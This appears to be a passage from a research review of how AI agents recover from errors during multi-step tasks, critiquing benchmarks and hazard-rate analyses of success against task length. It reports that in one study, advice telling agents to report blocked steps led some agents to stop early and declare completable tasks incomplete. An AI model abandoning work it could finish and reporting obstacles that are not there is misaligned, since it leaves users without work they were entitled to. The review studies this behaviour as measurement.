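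Nobody can observe the best possible strategy, so Vuddanti and Chittiprolu estimate ERR from the share of runs that succeed, R, and the cost of a run as a fraction of the most expensive one, C. They first calculate an efficiency score,

ES = R/(1 + 0.5C),

and then take ERR to be about 10 × (1 − ES). They report that this came within 5 per cent of the measured regret on four tool-use benchmarks, with four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and several recovery strategies. The derivation assumes that the faults follow the same distribution throughout a run, and the agreement breaks down when the outcomes vary a lot.

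Their "recovery rate" R is the success rate of whole runs, so it doesn't separate agents that make few errors from agents that repair many. An agent that makes few errors and repairs none can finish 100 work units as often as the running example, in 100 steps instead of 111. If a 100-step run costs half as much as the most expensive run, ERR is 5.2 for this agent and 5.3 for the running example.

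The agreement within 5 per cent also can't hold for every strategy. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu measure regret against the best strategy they tested for each model and benchmark, so that strategy has a measured regret of zero. But the formula gives it a positive regret unless it always succeeds at no cost.

Cho and colleagues built their models of agent runs from the order of activities alone. Across twelve public collections, the automata have between 7 and 43 states, one for each activity (such as searching, editing or running code) and one for the start. No state represents being in error, so a loop from searching to editing and back may be a repair or ordinary work.

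On one set of customer-service tasks, a single automaton could replay the runs of four different language models without a mismatch. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools and tasks shape the order of activities more than the model does. But recovery does depend on the model, as the ReInBench figures show, so whether the next activity fixes anything may matter more than which activity it is.

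The automata still contain some information about failure. In a collection of SWE-agent runs, a classifier that used the time spent in each state, error messages and similar features ranked a failed run as more likely to fail than a successful one about 80 per cent of the time. A simpler monitor, which flagged runs that kept returning to the same activities, had an F1 score of 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 from flagging every run. Flagging every run scored that high because 84 per cent of the runs failed.

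### Recovery after an earlier error

In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that their coding agent, SWE-agent, was less likely to complete an edit once an attempt at it had failed. Duan and colleagues used ReInBench to compare errors that follow a successful repair. They paired each repaired error with every later error in the same run, which gave 613 pairs. Agents repaired the later error in 76.0 per cent of pairs where it was of the same type as the first, such as typing into the wrong field twice, and in 47.5 per cent of pairs where the types differed.

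Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what they learned from the first repair. If so, r would rise during a run, and the chain's assumption that an agent returns to the same on-track state after each repair would be wrong.

But selection could produce the same difference, because an error type that an agent has already repaired is likely to be easy to repair. Suppose that agents never learn, and that they repair 87 per cent of errors of half the types and 16 per cent of the others. They would then repair 52 per cent of all errors, as in ReInBench, and 76 per cent of errors that follow a repaired one of the same type, which also matches the observed figure.

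The timing evidence also does not clearly show that agents learn from earlier repairs. Duan and colleagues found that the second repair took no more steps than the first in 79.4 per cent of same-type pairs and 63.5 per cent of all pairs. Because ties count as "no more steps", the figure would be above 50 per cent even without learning. It would be 59 per cent if both errors had a 0.30 probability of ending at each step, and 67 per cent if that probability were 0.50. The figure for all pairs is therefore about what chance would produce. The figure for same-type pairs is higher, but very quick repairs could produce it without learning, since a probability of 0.74 per step gives 79 per cent.

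The pairs are also not independent. A run with ten repaired errors of one type contributes 45 pairs, so a few runs in which the agent kept making and fixing the same error could account for much of the result. To separate learning from selection, an experimenter could replay runs to the second error and delete the first error and its repair from the history of half of them. Any difference in recovery between the halves would then come from whether the agent could see the first error and its repair.

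### Recovery and task success

Duan and colleagues also compared 727 runs with errors by how many of the errors the agent repaired.

| Errors repaired | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| All | 60.0% |
| Some | 18.0% |
| None | 20.6% |

In the three-state chain, a run with an unrepaired error either fails or ends in error. About a fifth of such runs completed the task, so some unrepaired errors must have been harmless, unless the labels or the scoring were wrong. It is harder to explain why 40 per cent of fully repaired runs failed. The annotators may have missed errors, the agent may have run out of steps, or the repair may have fixed the immediate problem but not its effects on the rest of the task.

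Runs in which the agent repairs only some of its errors seem to succeed no more often than runs in which it repairs none. The chain predicts this if one permanent error is enough to fail the task. However, a run must contain at least two errors for only some of them to be repaired, so the partly repaired runs probably include more of the hard tasks.

Task difficulty could also explain much of the gap between 60 and 20 per cent, since agents make more errors on harder tasks and have more trouble repairing them. Suppose repairs had no effect on success, and agents completed 70 per cent of easy tasks and 10 per cent of hard ones. If the two kinds were equally common, and agents repaired all their errors in 85 per cent of runs on easy tasks and 20 per cent of runs on hard ones, fully repaired runs would succeed 59 per cent of the time and the others 19 per cent. Repairs surely have some effect,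 but the gap alone doesn't show how large it is.

*Failure as a Process* makes a similar comparison between successful and failed runs. Signs of error were visible in 74 per cent of successful runs and 72 per cent of failed ones. Among the runs with such signs, agents responded to at least one sign in 92 per cent of the successful runs but only 37 per cent of the failed ones. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a run is more likely to succeed if the agent responds to an error and repairs it.

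#### Planting the errors

An experimenter can control for task difficulty by causing errors deliberately, so that the same task occurs with and without them. *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) gave agents tasks in GitLab, a platform for managing software projects. The agent had to read files, create an issue and a report, and check the result. The test software made some requests fail, for example by refusing changes for one or five seconds as if the agent had sent too many requests.

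Agents using GPT-4o mini produced the correct issue and report in 25 of 48 runs with such refusals, and in all 48 when the software automatically retried the failed request once. The tasks and faults were the same, so the retry caused the improvement.

Gupta's main comparison, with 1,944 planned runs, tested advice instead. When an agent tried to finish too early, it received either a list of the remaining steps with instructions or a neutral message that it could take one more turn. The advice lowered GPT-4o mini's success rate by 8.3 percentage points and made no clear difference for GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4.1. In all 20 cases where GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with the advice, the agent made no further attempt and reported that the task was incomplete. The advice included the sentence "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", which may have caused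 this. In a separate study with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the advice lowered the success rate by 7.9 percentage points.

Planted errors differ from the ones agents make themselves. Gupta's prompts contained the exact text of the issue and report, so the agent was unlikely to misunderstand the task, and many of the faults produced an explicit error message. In later experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every observed case in which recovery was possible, so such faults are now of little use for testing the strongest models. Hu and colleagues found that 57.3 per cent of the decisive errors in their failed runs were mistakes of planning or perception, such as using records from the wrong year. They estimate that in an earlier dataset with injected errors, 71.2 per cent were mistakes in carrying out an action, such as clicking in the wrong place. An agent faced with a planted error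 also doesn't hold the mistaken belief that would lead it to make that error.

#### Starting from real failures

Replaying failed runs lets the experimenter control the starting point while keeping errors that agents made themselves. *Recovery-Bench* (2025) starts agents on command-line tasks from the environments and action histories of failed runs. Models' results differed markedly from those on fresh starts. GPT-5 underperformed there but did significantly better in recovery. Error rates and recovery rates can therefore rank models differently, and the success rate from fresh starts doesn't determine either one.

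Hu and colleagues found that newer models solved far more tasks from a clean start than from their own failed runs. GPT 5.5 solved 85.0 per cent of the tasks in MyPCBench, a benchmark of everyday computer work, in at least one of three attempts from a clean start. It never solved more than 25.5 per cent when it started from its own failed runs. Part of the gap comes from a difference in the tasks, because Hu and colleagues joined several MyPCBench tasks into longer ones to produce the failures.

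Noticing the error helped little. Averaged over six agents, the success rate was 15.6 per cent in runs where the agent recognised the inherited error and 12.2 per cent in the other runs. Agents often identified a problem but left the damaged files or records unrepaired, or repaired only some of the consequences. In the chain with hidden and noticed errors, the repair rate w would limit recovery from these errors even if v were much higher.

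The best evidence that recovery itself improves success comes from a training experiment. Hu and colleagues trained one copy of the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 examples in which a failed run continues to a verified recovery, and another on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks. From a clean start, the original model solved 9.2 per cent of MyPCBench tasks, the copy trained on successes solved 13.8 per cent, and the copy trained on recoveries solved 24.5 per cent.

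A separate teacher model wrote some of the recovery examples, so they may have taught the trained model more than recovery. Even after this training, the model completed at most 4.7 per cent of the tasks when it resumed the original model's failed runs, and none when it took over 20 or more steps after the error.

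## What success-versus-length curves reveal about recovery

Replaying failed runs and labelling errors is slow, while success rates on tasks of different lengths already exist for dozens of models. An agent that never recovers can have the same half-life as one that does, so any evidence of recovery would have to be in the shape of the curve of success against length. A hazard that falls with length might mean the agent is getting better at correcting errors during a run, while a rising hazard might mean its errors are accumulating. Researchers have reported constant, falling and rising hazards, and two of these three findings come from the same data.

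### Constant, falling and rising hazards

In 2025, Ord explained METR's results by a constant hazard per minute of human working time. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), withdrew that hypothesis. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is

e^(−(t/s)^κ).

Here s sets the scale and κ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if κ is 1, falls with length if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. Estimates of κ for AI models clustered around 0.6 and were all significantly below 1, compared with about 0.37 for humans.

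If three workers each complete half of all one-hour tasks, their success rates on four-hour tasks would be 6 per cent with a constant hazard, 20 per cent with κ = 0.6 and 31 per cent with κ = 0.37. On 15-minute tasks the order reverses, with rates of 84, 74 and 66 per cent. Ord adds that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve, although the data can't settle which is right. He also notes that the task length at which success reaches 99 per cent is twenty times shorter on the Weibull curve.

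*Beyond pass@1* instead reports that success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts. The study used 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, divided into four groups by how long a human would need. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two agent designs, which gave 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler design, the average success rate was 76.3 per cent on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8 per cent at 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5 per cent at 30 to 120 minutes and 52.1 per cent above that.

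The claim depends on how much task length increases from one group to the next. The paper's baseline has task length double with each group, so success at 30 to 120 minutes should be the fourth power of success on the shortest tasks. But a 30-minute task is six times as long as a 5-minute one.

| Model | Success up to 5 minutes | Success at 30 to 120 minutes | Predicted if four times as long | Predicted if six times as long |
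|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 84.8% | 74% | 64% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 78.8% | 81% | 73% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 33% | 19% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 12.1% | 8% | 2% |

Even on the paper's baseline, only GLM-4.5 Air and Qwen3 30B did worse than predicted in this group, and no model did so on the longest tasks. If the tasks are six times as long, all ten models did better than predicted, although the results for those two are within the margin of error. Measured in human time, these results look more like a falling hazard. Measured in agent steps, they could look different, because a document task that takes a human 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

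*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* avoids this problem by varying the number of steps within the same kind of task. It tested nine models, three of them commercial, on four tasks: updating account balances, tracking a variable, editing a string, and following a hidden chain of links by calling a tool. Across 10,664 runs of up to 32 steps, a geometric curve, which implies a constant hazard, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. The only alternatives were a threshold and a straight line, so the comparison did not test for a gradually rising hazard. On the tool task, several models did much worse on long chains than a constant hazard allows.

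| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Qwen2.5-72B has a success rate of 0.87 at 8 links, and a constant hazard would give it 0.76 at 16. The rates are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from about 15 runs, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall from 13 successes at 8 links to 2 at 16. The paper's projections to longer tasks are less convincing. They combine an average reliability of 0.61 per step with success rates of 0.42 at 8 steps and 0.24 at 100, but if steps were independent and all had to succeed, the success rate at 8 steps would be 0.61 to the eighth power, or 0.02.

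### Two kinds of task that look like recovery

Suppose that an agent has a constant hazard within each task. At each task length, half of the tasks are easy for it, with a hazard of 0.002 per minute of human time, and half are hard, with a hazard of 0.02.

| Task length in minutes | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average | One constant hazard with the same 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
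| 45 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 90 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 180 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 360 | 0.49 | 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The hazard calculated from the averages falls from 0.011 per minute at the start to 0.005 at 90 minutes and 0.002 at 360, even though the agent's hazard on each task is constant. It falls because the mix of successes changes, as in the branch chain described earlier. Hard tasks contribute nearly a third of the successes at 45 minutes and almost none at 360. An analyst who sees only the averages could wrongly conclude that the agent becomes safer the longer it works because it learns to repair its mistakes.

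### What a curve can rule out

Ruiqi Zhao generalises this example in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026). METR's fitted curve has the form

1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the length at which half of the runs succeed and β is the steepness. If β is 1 or less, some mixture of constant hazards reproduces the curve exactly. The case β = 1 is easy to check. If hazards vary between tasks according to an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average success rate at length t is h/(h + t), which is METR's curve.

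Mixing can make a hazard seem to fall but never to rise, because the tasks with the highest hazards always drop out of the successes first. The curve therefore limits the hazard within tasks from one side only. To make this precise, Zhao assumes that a task of length t succeeds with probability

e^(−Z(t/s)^k),

where Z is the difficulty of the particular task and k is a shape that all tasks share. The hazard within a task falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Zhao proves that a curve with steepness β can come from any k of at least β, and from no smaller k. With β = 0.8, k could be 0.8, 1 or 2, and the curve would be identical at every length, however many tasks the benchmark contained.

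The same holds for the Weibull fits that changed Ord's mind. A κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6, so the hazard within each task could be falling, constant or rising. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard in every task and large differences between tasks, the fitted κ was 0.53.

If the curve is steep enough that β is above 1, the hazard must rise within tasks under Zhao's model. This holds when the length at which 80 per cent of runs succeed is more than a quarter of the length at which 50 per cent do. The tool task in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* gives stronger evidence of the same kind. Qwen2.5-72B's success rate falls from 0.87 at 8 links to less than 0.76 at 16. No mixture of constant hazards can produce that drop, so either the hazard rises along the chain or a long chain is harder from the start.

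### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of each task can provide information that the success-versus-length curve lacks. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is the square of the chance that one does, e^(−2Z(t/s)^k). Doubling the exponent has the same effect as making the task 2^(1/k) times as long, so the curve for "both runs succeed" is the single-run curve shifted 1/k doublings toward shorter tasks.

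In the example with easy and hard tasks, k is 1, so the shift is exactly one doubling of task length. Two runs of a 90-minute task both succeed with probability 0.36, which is the single-run success rate at 180 minutes. If instead all 90-minute tasks were equally difficult and the hazard really fell with length, the single-run curve could be the same, but two runs would both succeed with probability 0.50 × 0.50, or 0.25.

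A shift of less than one doubling means a rising hazard. When tasks differ more in difficulty, runs of the same task agree more and the average curve is flatter. If the runs agree strongly and the curve is still fairly steep, something within the tasks must be making it steeper. Zhao also proves the direction of the test without assuming the formula for k, by showing that the shift is at least one doubling if the average hazard up to length t never increases with t.

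Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that for 83 per cent of the combinations of model and task in METR's data, every run had the same outcome. If the runs were independent and succeeded at METR's fitted rates, the share would be about 60 per cent.

Zhao applied the test to METR's two public releases of run data, which contain 170 and 228 tasks. No model's 95 per cent interval for 1/k lay entirely above one, so the runs provide no evidence that hazards fall within tasks, though for most models they don't rule it out either. For the five strongest models in the older release, the intervals lay entirely below one, which points to a rising hazard. The estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54).

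The newer release gives a less clear answer. Nine of its ten strongest models had intervals entirely below one when Zhao used every pair of runs. But METR used an expert's estimate instead of timing human workers for 29 per cent of the tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian. When Zhao kept only the timed tasks, none of the ten intervals was entirely below one.

#### The conditions on the result

Runs that METR launched together may agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a shared faulty server or nearly identical text, and this would make a constant hazard look like a rising one. Zhao therefore also compared runs from different batches. All five intervals in the older release stayed below one, as did three of the five he could calculate in the newer release. He found no clear sign that runs in the same batch agreed more than others, but his test would usually have missed a modest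 effect. Comparing runs from different batches also can't remove a correlation that all batches share.

The test also requires that long tasks have the same mix of difficulties as short ones, and that METR's formula describes the average curve. Drawing conclusions about what happens during a run also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. This assumption can't be checked with METR's data, because they never include the same task at two lengths.

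Success-versus-length curves may not show how failures accumulate during a run. Nguyen and Fithian found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises steadily with human time below and above that range. If human time measured progress through a run, agents would almost stop failing after the second minute and start again after the thirtieth. More plausibly, human time is a poor guide to difficulty in that range. *Beyond pass@1* also found that GLM-4.5 Air was far more likely to fail before finishing its first subtask when the whole task was very long, so long tasks did not begin like short ones.

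Without the assumption, a k above 1 means only that a task's difficulty for the agent grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it. Zhao considers METR's data consistent with both interpretations.

### Experiments that separate recovery from difficulty

The most direct remedy is to run the same task several times at each of several lengths. In the example with two kinds of task, the falling hazard disappears when the analyst looks at each task separately. An easy task succeeds at rates of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.70 as its length doubles, each rate the square of the one before, and a hard task follows the same rule.

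Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe two ways to build such tasks. They define length as the smallest number of actions an ideal agent would need, so repeated failures don't add length. They lengthen a task either by inserting steps that no agent can skip, such as permission checks, or by joining several independent tasks into one. Joined tasks are easier to interpret, because the experimenter can measure the success rate of each part alone and compare the product with the success rate of the whole. Inserted steps may be easier or harder than the original ones, which would change the hazard for reasons unrelated to length.

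Another useful test would be to score the first quarter of a long task and compare it with the same work given as a separate task. If the agent does worse when it knows more work will follow, a long task can't be treated as a short task with more steps added.

Comparing runs of the same tasks under different conditions can also show what affects the hazard. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, agents attempted identical tasks with their full history and with a shortened one. Each doubling of the length lowered the log-odds of success by 0.44 with the full history and by 0.69 with the shortened one. Since the tasks were identical, differences in difficulty can't explain the steeper decline with the shortened history.

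All these designs measure the hazard, so they can't separate the agent in the running example from one that makes 0.0051 errors per unit and repairs none, since both complete 100 work units with probability 0.60. Planting an error at the first step does separate them, because the first agent still succeeds with probability 0.83 × 0.60, or 0.50, while the second always fails. Twenty runs of each would be enough to show the difference. The first agent's success rate with the planted error divided by its rate without it, 0.50/0.60, is its coverage c for errors of that kind. Planting errors late in the run as well would show whether the agent becomes worse at repairing them.

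Analysts still need step-level logs to estimate q and c for the errors that agents make themselves. Pooling easy and hard tasks also distorts estimates from logs, so analysts have to compare early and late steps within repeated runs of one task. If the hazard does rise within those runs, they can also use the logs to tell whether the agent is making more errors or repairing fewer of them.
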